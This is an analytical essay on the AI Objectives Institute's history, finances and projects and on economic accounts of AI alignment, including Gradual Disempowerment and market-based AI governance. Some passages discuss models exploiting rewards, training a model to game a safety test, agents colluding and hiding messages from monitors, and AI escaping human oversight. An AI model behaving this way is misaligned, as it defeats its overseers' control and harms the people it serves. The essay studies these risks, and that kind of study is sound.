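An AI researcher might take from this literature a result that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. They studied jobs in which the employer can measure some tasks but not others, and showed that a weak incentive can be better than a strong one when an important task is hard to measure. Suppose a call centre needs its staff to answer calls and fix the faults that callers report, and the value of a day's work is the hours spent on calls multiplied by the hours spent on faults. An employee on a flat salary works 8 hours, divides them equally as the manager asked,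 and produces 4 × 4 = 16. The manager can count calls, so she introduces a bonus for each one. The employee now works 10 hours but spends 9 of them on calls, so the manager pays more for a day's work worth only 9 × 1 = 9.

The warning carries over to AI more easily than the remedy does. An AI developer who rewards only what is easy to count should expect the system to neglect the rest, increasingly so as training pushes harder on the reward. But the flat salary worked because the employee was willing to do a reasonable day's work without a bonus. A new neural network doesn't start with such a disposition, so whatever it does under a constant reward has to come from earlier training.

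Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield gave most weight to the law and custom that fill the gaps in a human contract. If a removal firm agrees to empty a third-floor flat by noon, its workers will not drop the piano out of the window to save time. The contract doesn't mention pianos, but the workers know what customers expect, and a court would treat reasonable care as part of the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI researchers to work out how a machine could fill gaps in the same way, by learning to interpret its instructions in light of the norms of its society.

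This is evidence that economics has something to offer AI alignment, but it gives little support to the claim about markets. A contract has a principal who wants something, so we can ask whether the agent is delivering it. In a market of millions of people, no one is the principal. The paper supports a comparison between AI systems and employees, and that comparison would hold even if the critic on LessWrong were right that markets have no objective.

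The person who replied to the newsletter thought it more plausible to use ideas from AI alignment to improve capitalism, but admitted knowing much less about that. The institute forecasts that organisations will hand more decisions to software, which would make this direction more promising. If a company sets its prices with a program, a regulator could demand a copy, run it against copies of rivals' programs, and watch whether prices drift upwards. The regulator cannot run this test on a sales manager to find out whether she would quietly follow a rival's price rises. As software takes over more of the decisions in a market, regulators can inspect more of how that market works.

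Researchers could test whether lessons from institutions carry over to AI. Many public services have tried to stop staff from gaming their targets by changing the measure without notice, auditing at random, or combining several measures. An AI team could try these remedies on a model that has learned to exploit its reward, and see whether they rank in the same order of effectiveness as in hospitals or schools. If the order matched across several problems, experience with institutions would help AI developers decide what to try first. Otherwise, the resemblance between the two kinds of failure would be of little practical use.

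### Whether the project was political

The harshest criticism came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who had a say in the institute's funding as one of the recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round in the second half of 2021. He published his thoughts on the process that December. The fund had already recommended a grant to the institute, which it could do without every recommender's agreement.

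Mowshowitz thought the institute would do harm. He wrote that its principle was to bring AI "under democratic control" and then use AI to enforce the group's own political agenda. He objected to anyone doing this, whatever their politics. He compared AI to a poisoned banana and said the institute would add more poison while making sure the monkeys fought over who got it. He also strongly opposed the politics he believed the institute had.

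Mowshowitz had deliberately left out a link to the institute's website because he didn't want to send attention to something he considered harmful. Another commenter complained of spending several minutes looking for the site. The commenter doubted that the grant was a great use of money, but couldn't see why it was obviously harmful. After Mowshowitz explained, the commenter recalled that one of the institute's pages contained the phrase "through democratic consultation", which hadn't stood out before.

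Eckersley replied politely that the founders had most likely explained themselves badly, but that Mowshowitz might have deep and reasonable criticisms they should take into account. He wrote that the group was trying hard to avoid "an inherent object-level political agenda", meaning a view about which goals society should pursue, and wanted input from people with different politics. He offered to talk and try to find where they really disagreed. Mowshowitz was willing to have a call, but replied that if the institute had no political agenda, its communications were "highly misleading", because they seemed clearly to indicate one. He also thought their disagreements went beyond politics.

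Another commenter suggested that people who hear that capitalism could be improved may worry that the speaker is toning down a more radical plan to win mainstream support. The commenter didn't accuse the institute of this, but thought its phrase about transforming capitalism could give some readers that impression. *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also argues that existing economic arrangements fall short, but the commenter recalled no such alarm about it and guessed that its use of the vocabulary of academic economics had reassured readers.

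That would explain a bad first impression, but the impression may still have been right. Mowshowitz named no policy in the exchange that the institute wanted to impose, so his charge of a hidden programme rests on his reading of its tone. His other complaint is harder to dismiss, because democratic control is a political position. Eckersley partly conceded this when he wrote that the institute might take positions on how economic goals should be chosen. Eckersley's defence depends on whether a group can hold views about that procedure without favouring some of its results.

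A simple vote shows how difficult that is. Suppose 100 residents have to decide what to do about a polluting factory, and they rank the options like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Do nothing | Tax it | Ban it |
| 35 | Ban it | Tax it | Do nothing |
| 25 | Tax it | Ban it | Do nothing |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the town does nothing. If the least popular option drops out and the top two go to a second round, the tax is eliminated, its 25 supporters switch to the ban, and the ban beats doing nothing by 60 to 40. If the town compares the options in pairs, the tax wins, beating doing nothing by 60 to 40 and the ban by 65 to 35. All three are respectable voting rules, but they produce different results from the same opinions, so anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the rankings can decide the policy. The organisers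 also decide who takes part, and they may exclude people downstream who live in the next town.

Negishi's theorem raises another problem, which no voting rule can avoid. The market gave Ann three times Ben's weight because she was three times as rich, but a vote would count them equally. Moving a decision from the market to a public consultation therefore shifts influence from richer people to poorer ones, even if the organisers have no opinion about the outcome. Leaving the decision to the market isn't neutral either, because it preserves Ann's greater influence.

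In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state can avoid trying to promote one way of life over another, but it cannot stop its institutions from influencing which ways of life do well. By that standard, the institute could honestly claim not to be aiming at a particular economic policy, but it couldn't claim that democratic consultation favours nobody. Readers who preferred the market's weights therefore had a reason to object.

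Mowshowitz objected to political control of AI because he didn't want people to treat AI as a prize that a political process hands out. His objection would remain even if the institute found a perfectly fair procedure. The best answer is that somebody has to choose an AI system's goals. Without a public process, a company's executives and engineers choose them, and outsiders may never learn what they considered. Mowshowitz could respond that customers can leave one company for another, while a single public process would bind everyone, including those who lost the vote. The case for public control is much stronger if there will be only a few AI systems that everybody has to live with than if there will be many with different goals.

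The charge that the institute has a hidden agenda is easier to test. The institute could publish its rules for choosing participants and counting their views before a consultation starts, then let a group with opposite politics run the same procedure on the same question. If the two consultations reached similar conclusions, the organisers' politics probably had little effect on the result. If the institute published a recommendation that its own staff disliked, that would also be evidence against the charge.

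## The institute after Eckersley's death

Eckersley died on 2 September 2022, soon after being diagnosed with cancer and about nine months after Mowshowitz published his attack on the institute. The group he left behind was small, with an ambitious agenda, no finished product and, as its later accounts show, very little money.

### The succession

About a week before he died, Eckersley approached Deger Turan, an AI entrepreneur, about leading the institute, Greenberg reported in WIRED the following March. Eckersley also left a draft will naming the institute as heir to his US assets. The draft shows how much the project mattered to him, but a court might not honour it because he never signed it.

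Turan had taken the job by 6 March 2023, according to a news item from IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. That month Eckersley's friends and colleagues held a memorial for him that also served as a soft launch for the institute, which then had nine core contributors. It had reported two employees for 2021, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because a contributor may be a contractor or a volunteer.

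Turan was new, but most of the other senior people were not. The Cause IQ profile *Ai Objectives Institute*, which summarises the 2021 tax return, lists Eckersley as president and chief science officer and Gallagher as secretary. Timothy Telleen-Lawton was treasurer and Anders Sandberg was vice president, both unpaid. Gallagher, Telleen-Lawton and Sandberg were all still involved in 2024.

By then the institute had changed leaders again. The 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces on its website of nonprofit filings, lists Colleen McKenzie as full-time executive director, with total pay of $163,347. Gallagher chaired the board and also worked full time. Tasha McCauley, who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, was also a board member.

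In 2024 Turan became chief executive of Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and kept a seat on the institute's board. The institute's tax return lists Turan as working an average of five hours a week for pay of $50,996. That pay is high for those hours, so it may include a period of full-time work before the move.

### Where the money came from

The institute nearly ran out of money. The table combines its tax returns with the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. The 2022 figures for spending and reserves are estimates based on the accounts for 2021 and 2023.

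| Year | Gifts and grants received | Spending | Reserves at year end | Recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $436,500 | $85,689 | $350,812 | $485,000 |
| 2022 | $35,063 | about $333,000 | about $52,000 | none |
| 2023 | $1,631,329 | $907,781 | $776,452 | $492,000 |
| 2024 | $1,825,675 | $1,106,174 | $1,500,206 | $538,000 |

The institute received $436,500 in 2021, exactly 90 per cent of the $485,000 grant that the fund had recommended. This suggests that Jaan Tallinn made the grant and that a host charity kept a tenth of it as a fee. If so, Tallinn provided all the money the institute received in its first year.

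Little more money came in during 2022. The year's income matches, to the dollar, a grant that Cause IQ lists from the Foresight Institute. The institute entered 2023 with enough money for about two months at the rate it had been spending. The whitepaper, the memorial and the soft launch all came in the next ten weeks or so, when the staff badly needed new donors.

The fund's recommendations for 2023 and 2024 add up to $1.03 million, less than a third of the $3.46 million the institute received in those two years. The public version of the return omits the other donors' names, so it doesn't show whether any money ever came from Eckersley's estate. One gift in 2024 was cryptocurrency worth $511,221, more than a quarter of that year's income.

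Most of the money still came from a few people or organisations. US charities must calculate what share of their support comes from the general public, counting gifts from most donors only up to 2 per cent of total support. For the institute, that limit was about $79,000 per donor over four years. Of the $3.9 million it had received since 2021, $3.1 million was above the limit, leaving 21 per cent as public support. A public charity normally needs a third, or at least a tenth along with other evidence that it seeks broad support. The requirement doesn't apply in an organisation's first five years, so the institute had time to broaden its support.

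In 2024 the institute earned $4,179 from contract fees and other programme income, about 0.4% of what it spent. Research charities often rely on donations, but the institute also makes software for governments and other organisations, some of which could presumably pay for it. For now, its survival depends more on whether donors like its work than on whether users do.

### A charity from 2021 or from 2024

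The institute began in 2021, but public databases date its charity status to 2024. The Holdings profile *Ai Objectives Institute* lists September 2024 as the date the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, ruled on the institute's tax exemption.

The institute could still have been tax-exempt before then. US law generally lets a new nonprofit treat itself as exempt while it waits for a ruling, and the exemption normally dates back to its founding if it applied within 27 months. The institute filed a charity's tax return for 2021. The Holdings profile shows no revocation, so the institute doesn't appear to have lost its status and regained it.

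The way the grants were paid is consistent with a first IRS ruling in 2024. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund again paid through a host, this time the Goodly Institute instead of the Foresight Institute. From 2024 it listed the AI Objectives Institute itself as the receiving charity. However, the institute's Cause IQ profile, whose update history ends in December 2023, already describes it as eligible for tax-deductible gifts. The IRS may have recognised the institute earlier and issued a second ruling in 2024, or Cause IQ may have updated that entry without recording the change.

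The practical gain for the institute was that large donors could pay it directly. If a host did keep a tenth of the first grant, the same percentage of the 2024 grant would have cost the institute $53,800, about what it spent on all its fundraising that year.

### The strategy of 2023

Under Turan, the staff had to turn Eckersley's broad idea into a list of things that nine people could do. They followed the principle of differential technological development, which means getting protective technologies ready first, and drew heavily on a 2022 paper on the subject by Sandbrink and colleagues.

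If cheap voice cloning reaches the public three years before banks have a reliable way to check who is calling, fraudsters will have three years to exploit the gap. Delaying voice cloning by two years or developing the check two years sooner would cut the gap to one year. Every developer would have to agree to the delay, but one capable team might be able to develop the check sooner on its own.

In its strategy post, the AI Objectives Institute argued that differential development can make progress without directly opposing existing incentives. This explains much of the strategy's appeal for a small organisation. The institute also argued that the approach doesn't require perfect predictions about new technology and it is never too late to start, although starting early may help more.

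Companies will probably build a protective tool without a charity's help if they can make money from it, but somebody has to keep paying for a tool that isn't profitable. The institute's staff aimed to build the unprofitable kind. In its Protocol Labs Network directory entry, the institute emphasizes experiments "not on the default path of for-profit ventures". This is sensible work for a charity, but it means relying on donors, whereas Eckersley had wanted to change the incentives that leave such tools unbuilt.

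It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. The staff gave the example of tools for spotting machine-generated content. A forger could test fakes against such a tool and keep changing them until they passed. So although the strategy needs fewer predictions than a detailed plan would, it still needs a judgement about who will use a tool most and for what.

The staff explained their priorities by comparing humanity's position to an escape room, where people with limited time must solve puzzles, work together and stay calm in a confusing place. The institute had a line of research for each of these needs.

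The institute called its research on solving the puzzles *sociotechnical alignment*, which means designing AI systems and the institutions around them so that people can govern both. For instance, a bank that uses AI to approve loans needs a model that follows its lending rules and someone with the authority and information to overrule the model. *Scalable coordination*, which included Talk to the City, covered ways for much larger groups to deliberate and cooperate. Research on *human autonomy* dealt with people's ability to understand what is happening to them and act on their own judgement.

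The staff also said they had no plans for technical alignment research or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, unless the work was connected to social systems. They regarded this research as essential but left it to others. They also would not try to make models more powerful.

The institute classed a failure to deal with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, as a failure of social coordination, and expected better public deliberation and global coordination to reduce that risk. Societies that argue well will plausibly handle AI better. But a consultation tool reduces the risk only if the people in charge of dangerous systems use what they learn from it. They might understand public opinion perfectly and still race their competitors, like the two boat captains in the fishing example, who both know they are catching too much.

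### The smaller projects

The institute called itself a research incubator. In 2023 it had a handful of contributors and at least half a dozen projects, most of which seem to have stopped at the prototype stage.

The most ambitious project was the prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, the modular design of human and AI components. Each component was to have a limited job that others could verify, and people would oversee the connections between them. A hospital might use one program to forecast admissions, a second to draft the staff rota and a third to check the rota against the rules on working hours, with a manager approving each handover. The hospital could replace the forecasting program without changing the other two.

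The prototype's first test was to match or beat a single large model in small, well-defined learning environments. This was a good test, because few organisations will accept a safer design that does the job much worse. Passing it would still have left the harder problem of making sure that each component uses the others' outputs correctly. For example, a hospital's forecasting program might report the average number of patients while its rota program treats that number as the maximum. Each program would do its own job correctly, but the hospital would be short of nurses on every busy night.

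No result from that test seems to have been published. The institute's entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide (2023), a directory of technology for public life, was last updated in March 2024 and by then no longer listed the architecture among the institute's projects. David Dalrymple, who proposed the architecture, developed related work further at ARIA, a British government research agency, where he had a much larger budget.

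Mindful Mirror, apparently the same project as one called Moral Mirror, was a prototype AI-assisted journal meant to help users learn more about themselves and what they wanted. It applied the founding idea to individuals, who may also be pursuing a goal, such as a salary or a number of followers, that leaves out much of what matters. The obvious risk was that such a program is also well placed to influence what its users want. The project too was missing from the directory by March 2024.

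Lucid Lens was meant to help readers understand where online content came from and what its makers were trying to achieve. Intent is much harder to establish than origin. A program can often trace a photograph to an earlier copy, but it has to interpret intent, and readers who distrust its judgement will ignore it. The project lasted longer than Mindful Mirror, and the March 2024 entry lists a tool called StraightLines by Lucid Lens.

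The AI Supply Chain Observatory dealt most directly with markets. It was designed to give early warning of supply chain disruptions and trace their causes. A manufacturer usually knows its own suppliers but not its suppliers' suppliers. Suppose a carmaker buys the same part from two companies to be safe, and both companies buy their resin from one factory. A fire there stops both deliveries, and the carmaker may learn that its suppliers shared a source only when the parts fail to arrive. Prices will rise after the fire, but they may not give the carmaker any reason to prepare beforehand. Someone who could see the whole chain might have warned it that both suppliers relied on the same factory.

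The information is hard to get because companies often treat their supplier lists as trade secrets. The observatory was still active in 2025, when it held a hackathon. This makes it the longest-lived of the smaller projects, though a hackathon is better evidence of continuing interest than of a working warning system.

The accounts show which work the institute chose to keep. According to the return on Siviq, it spent $905,982 on its programmes in 2024, divided like this:

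| Programme | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to the City | $548,323 | 61% |
| Research and writing | $199,737 | 22% |
| Moral learning | $104,339 | 12% |
| Other programmes and events | $53,583 | 6% |

The budget has no separate line for the observatory or Lucid Lens, so neither can have been a large part of it. Moral learning was a newer programme on what it would mean for an AI system to represent human values. Its researchers wanted to find out which values an LLM already represents, then add what was missing through a separate layer of explicit reasoning. This interest led early on to a paper on how LLMs represent moral value and pleasure, which Anna Leshinskaya and Alek Chakroff presented in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

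An incubator should expect to drop most of its ideas, and it would have been hard for so few people to finish all of these. It was reasonable to concentrate on the tool that had found users, but doing so left the 2023 strategy lopsided. Scalable coordination received most of the money, while the best-known projects on sociotechnical alignment and human autonomy faded within about a year.

### The institute in 2026

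The institute had seven employees in 2024, and about 40 per cent of its spending went to outside contractors. Without new gifts, its reserves at the end of that year would have lasted about 16 months at the same rate of spending.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended nothing for the institute in 2025. In the 2026 round it recommended $312,000, again from Tallinn for general support, which the staff can spend as they choose. This was 42 per cent less than in 2024 and would have covered three to four months of spending at the 2024 rate. Many organisations in the 2026 round also received money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, but the institute did not.

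The institute has also communicated with the public less often. Reletter's *AOI's Newsletter*, a catalogue page for the institute's mailing list, shows 14 issues. After September 2024, the next three came out in December 2024, June 2025 and February 2026, so the gaps grew from three months to six and then eight. A small team may have been too busy to write, and a newsletter is a poor measure of research. The staff were still publishing in early 2026, more than three years after Eckersley's death.

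The institute's description of itself has changed to include free markets. In the March 2024 entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, the institute wanted AI and future economic systems to serve human objectives with the help of "broad public input and scalable cooperation". In March 2026 its home page had "broad public input, free markets and scalable cooperation". The page also described the institute as a lab for "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures".

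The new wording would probably have reassured some readers who were alarmed in 2021 by talk of transforming capitalism. It may reflect a change of emphasis or an attempt to appeal to different donors, or it may state more clearly what Eckersley had meant when he denied wanting to dismantle markets. In a job notice on the same page, the institute sought engineers and writers but put economists first, which suggests that its interest in economics was more than a matter of wording.

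## Later research on markets and institutions

In January 2025, people connected with the institute published two papers that developed its founding idea in different ways. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warned that once markets and governments can run without human work, they may stop serving people. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, proposed using markets to make AI developers more careful. Both papers are about incentives, as Eckersley's work was, but neither relies on his claim that a market has an objective function.

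Both papers were only partly the institute's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* had six authors, including Deger Turan, who by then ran Metaculus, and its two lead authors worked outside the institute. On the other paper, Philip Moreira Tomei and Matija Franklin listed the institute among their affiliations, but Rupal Jain did not.

### When institutions can do without people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the degree to which any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. They think today's institutions are fairly well aligned, for two reasons. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Institutions also need people, which they consider the more important reason. This need is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

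In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. The people whom firms pay to work also decide, as consumers, what firms can sell. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to build schools. Rulers who live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less, though a dictator still needs police who will obey. Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

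AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people could move to others, but an AI system that can do nearly all mental work leaves few other tasks for them. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals, so its managers may reluctantly hand decisions to AI. Governments face the same pressure from rival states. As wages fall, firms have less reason to make what workers want. The government collects its taxes from AI companies and uses automated police that don't refuse orders.

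People might lose their influence but remain comfortable, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

Normally one institution might correct another. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But this would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to prevent such a tax. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

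### An omission that starts to matter

Suppose a government cares only about its own revenue. If it spends *s* billion dollars on schools and hospitals, it collects 20√*s* billion in tax from a healthier and better-educated workforce. It keeps the most when it spends 100 billion and collects 200 billion. If AI then takes over three quarters of the work, the same spending raises only 5√*s* billion from workers. The government's best level of spending falls by 94 per cent, to 6.25 billion, even though taxes on AI companies may leave it richer than before.

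The government has the same objective in both cases. It never included the citizens' welfare, so in Eckersley's terms a component was missing from the start. The omission did limited harm as long as the government raised money by helping citizens.

In the example of the polluting factory, the government could use a tax to add the missing term to the factory's objective. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the government's own objective is incomplete. Citizens would have to make it value their welfare while they were losing the influence that their labour, taxes and military service had given them. The paper is therefore more pessimistic than Eckersley's account, which assumed that somebody would still be able to correct the objective.

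The objection that markets have no "source code" also doesn't apply to this argument. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that people and firms respond to their own incentives, and the critic on LessWrong explained bad outcomes in much the same way. Where Negishi's theorem does apply, it makes the economic part of the argument exact. Ann had three times Ben's weight in the market's objective because she was three times as rich. If Ben's income came from wages and an AI system cut them to a third, Ann's weight would rise to nine times his, and the market would do less for Ben even though it worked as well as before.

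Dropping the objective function removes the means of calculating how large a correction should be. Economists could work out that each boat on the lake should pay 3 an hour. Nobody can do that for the alignment of a whole society, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for measuring it. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. The second measure could be misleading, because a company could pay someone to sign whatever the software decides.

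### Who would hold the power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long set of notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that human labour may lose its value but argues that people will still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners. Competition doesn't force owners to give property to machines, since they can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible and hand over the proceeds. Most people could lose their influence this way, but shareholders, senior officials and the heads of AI companies would keep theirs. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

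The example of Ann and Ben supports this criticism. Ben's weight falls and Ann's rises, so no influence passes to machines. Both would lose influence only if AI systems owned property themselves, or if Ann owned things she no longer controlled.

Defenders of the paper think the latter could happen. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, asked how kings who had once owned everything ended up as figureheads. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with a large share of the country's wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. These cases show that owners can fall behind in a changing economy. They are weaker evidence that everyone can, because power passed to other people. English kings also lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not through a gradual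 change that went unnoticed.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised another objection. He argued that an AI system that faithfully served one person would warn that person about a coming loss of power and look for ways to prevent it. If so, solving the ordinary alignment problem might also solve this one. In an online reply, Duvenaud agreed that the paper had not directly addressed the objection, and that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough. But he was unsure whether collective action problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Rival states with brilliant AI diplomats might end an arms race, or the diplomats might find cleverer ways to threaten each other.

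The two boat captains face this problem on a small scale. Perfect advisers would tell them that both would earn more by fishing less, but would also tell each captain to fish longer if the other cut back. The advice helps only if the captains can make a deal and check that both keep it. AI might make checking easy, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that world leaders will manage this because there are few of them and they meet repeatedly. That seems plausible for a treaty between two governments, but less so for thousands of companies deciding how much human oversight to keep.

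The critics have the stronger argument about whether all humans would lose power, because the paper hasn't explained how the last few owners and officials would lose control of systems that obey them. But much of the paper's warning still holds, since its critics largely accept that institutions would have less reason to serve people whose work they didn't need. It may make little difference to most people whether machines or a few dozen humans end up with the power.

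Zvi Mowshowitz, who had opposed the institute's funding in 2021, wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he was in "violent agreement" with the paper, though this doesn't mean he had changed his mind about the institute. He took the economist Tyler Cowen to be assuming that people would own, and so control, every AI system. Mowshowitz replied that many owners would set their systems to run independently, because systems that wait for instructions would lose to those that don't.

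Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight, faster democratic processes and AI delegates that represent individual people. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since the more a limit holds people back, the more they gain by evading it, and they admit that nobody has a plausible complete plan. Mowshowitz also doubted the remedies. He thought that human overseers would achieve little if they couldn't follow the decisions and risked losing their jobs whenever they slowed things down.

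Some later researchers have looked for the process in its early stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs, suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. For example, if some lawyers send out AI-drafted contracts almost unread and charge half the usual fee, and clients choose on price, careful lawyers will lose work. Contracts will then reflect lawyers' judgement less and less, although a lawyer still signs each one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more critical, and points out that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power.

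### Using markets to govern AI developers

Tomei and colleagues are much more hopeful about competition. They treat uncertainty about AI risk as a market failure, in which firms neither measure their own risks properly nor pay for the harm they do to others. They propose giving insurers, auditors, large customers and investors better information, so that careful developers get more business and cheaper financing. They don't claim that markets alone can protect society, and they want governments to help create these incentives.

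They describe an investor's choice with the formula

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

where *RAV* is the project's value after an allowance for risk, *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) is how widely the return may vary, and *λ* is the investor's dislike of risk. Suppose a developer can release a system now, with an expected return of $10 million and a spread of $6 million, or test it for longer, with an expected return of $9 million and a spread of $2 million. An investor with a *λ* of 0.1 values the early release at $9.4 million and the tested one at $8.8 million, and so prefers to release now. With a *λ* of 0.5, the values are $7 million and $8 million, and the investor prefers to wait.

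The four mechanisms differ in how they reward the developer for waiting. The table's last column lists some problems that Tomei and colleagues mention and others that follow from the incentives.

| Mechanism | What a careful developer gains | What others need to know | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Lower premiums and wider cover | Past incidents, error rates and test results | Leave near misses out of the records |
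| Auditing | Trust from customers and investors | How the system performs on agreed tests, with access to check | Train for the test or choose a lenient auditor |
| Procurement | Large contracts | Whether the product meets a measurable standard, and what goes wrong after delivery | Supply a safer version only to strict buyers |
| Due diligence | Cheaper capital | Comparable figures on risks and safety spending | Relabel ordinary work as safety work |

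Insurance has the most direct effect. When premiums rose for American commercial buildings, some owners put on new roofs to get better terms. An AI developer might pay $2 million a year for cover, or $1.2 million if its model passes a test for dangerous advice. Fixing the model properly costs $500,000, so the developer gains $300,000 in the first year. But if it can pass by spending $50,000 to train the model to recognise the test questions, it gains $750,000 and the danger remains, as with the hidden waste pipe. The insurer has a strong reason to look for this trick, because it pays when something goes wrong.

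Insurers also rely on losses being fairly independent. If a thousand companies build products on the same model, one fault could produce a thousand claims in a week. To spread such losses more widely, Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster happens. But a disaster can cause losses without meeting the bond's definition, and then the insurer doesn't get the money.

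Auditors have a weaker incentive than insurers if the company they inspect also pays them. The paper's example of auditing is Zoom, which hired outside security firms after its encryption was criticized and then improved the encryption. Zoom was already under heavy public pressure, so the case doesn't show how much the audits alone achieved. Tomei and colleagues also cite a list of 43 questionable practices that can make AI systems look more capable than they are, all of which an auditor could miss by relying on the developer's own benchmark scores.

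Procurement works best when one buyer is too large to ignore. The US military spends $916 billion a year, and its suppliers accept demanding rules to get a share. NASA's requirements for the Apollo missions had a similar effect on aerospace firms. But large companies can more easily afford to comply than small ones, so a strict standard may protect established developers from competition. The paper proposes lighter disclosure rules for start-ups, which would help them compete but could also encourage a large company to put its riskiest work in a small subsidiary.

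The example for due diligence, the checks that investors make before they commit money, is the least persuasive. Investors will reward safety when they expect it to be profitable. After BP's 2010 oil spill cost the company $65 billion and, for a time, more than half its market value, investors demanded fuller disclosure, and BP put money into renewable energy. But investors' checks had not prevented the spill, and in 2025 BP cut its renewables plans while investors pressed for higher profits.

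All four mechanisms depend on standard disclosures. Tomei and colleagues list seven areas, including where training data came from, how much energy a model uses, how its developer wants it to behave, and how it performs under deliberate attack. They also want companies to report each quarter how much computing power they use for safety. Companies could easily inflate that figure, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Tomei and colleagues know that inconsistent measures let companies in "green" investment funds look better than they were, and hope common standards will prevent the same problem in AI.

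Better disclosure might also make investors bolder. In the paper's model, a lack of information can make *λ* either too high or too low. If secrecy had raised the investor's *λ* from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example above, full disclosure would bring it back to 0.1, and the investor would switch to the early release. That could help AI adoption, which the authors also want, but it wouldn't make the system safer.

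The formula has a larger gap, which Eckersley would have recognised. As the paper notes, expected returns leave out externalities unless somebody puts them in. Suppose the early release is likely to cause $5 million of harm to strangers who cannot sue. The investor still prefers it, because neither the expected return nor its spread changes. An insurer has no reason to charge for the harm either, since it will never receive a claim. Usually a legislature or a court has to make them account for harm to outsiders, so these markets depend on liability law more than the paper's emphasis on private incentives suggests.

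The two papers of January 2025 also make opposite predictions about competition. Tomei and colleagues expect companies to copy rivals who profit from being careful, while Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to those that don't. Both could be right at different times. Insurance and procurement can discipline developers as long as human customers hold the money and understand what they are buying. If AI systems come to make most purchases and set most insurance premiums, how well the market disciplines developers will depend on those systems' goals.

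### Other economic accounts of alignment

Researchers elsewhere had compared AI with economic systems before the institute existed. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) drew analogies between AI systems and economic entities, and built on Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work on incomplete contracts. Several papers from 2026 continue in this direction, but their resemblance to the institute's ideas isn't evidence that the institute influenced them.

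*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Eckersley's original claim. It argues that AI built in an economy that doesn't serve human wellbeing is unlikely to serve it either. The paper identifies endless GDP growth as the faulty goal and draws its remedies from post-growth economics, whose supporters want rich countries to put wellbeing, equality and the environment ahead of growth.

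One of these remedies is *satisficing*, which means aiming for enough of something instead of as much as possible. Another is a cap on resource use. Suppose new chips halve the energy an AI system needs for each answer, and the lower price makes people ask three times as many questions. Total energy use then rises by half. A cap would limit the total however popular the service became, whereas a tax would do so only if the government had guessed demand correctly.

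O'Neill and colleagues and Tomei and colleagues both start from bad incentives, but O'Neill's group wants to restrain growth, while Tomei's wants to make AI safe enough for more companies to buy. Calling the economy misaligned evidently doesn't settle what its goal should be. O'Neill and colleagues also write that developers in a growth-driven economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth. This step in their argument is weak because developers mostly train models to predict text, complete tasks and earn good ratings. Pressure for profit affects which tasks developers choose, but it doesn't give the model growth as a goal.

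In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) address groups of AI agents that behave well individually but badly together, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high. They build on a Google DeepMind proposal and would have software monitor the agents, enforce explicit rules, and hand out rewards and penalties. If colluding earns an agent $500 a day and the monitor catches it one day in four, the fine must exceed $2,000 to make colluding unprofitable. If the agents learn to hide their messages and the monitor catches them only one day in fifty, the fine must exceed $25,000. This system is close to the "algorithmic approach" to missing incentives that Eckersley wanted. The approach suits a marketplace for AI agents better than a national economy, because the marketplace has source code and an operator who can change the rules.

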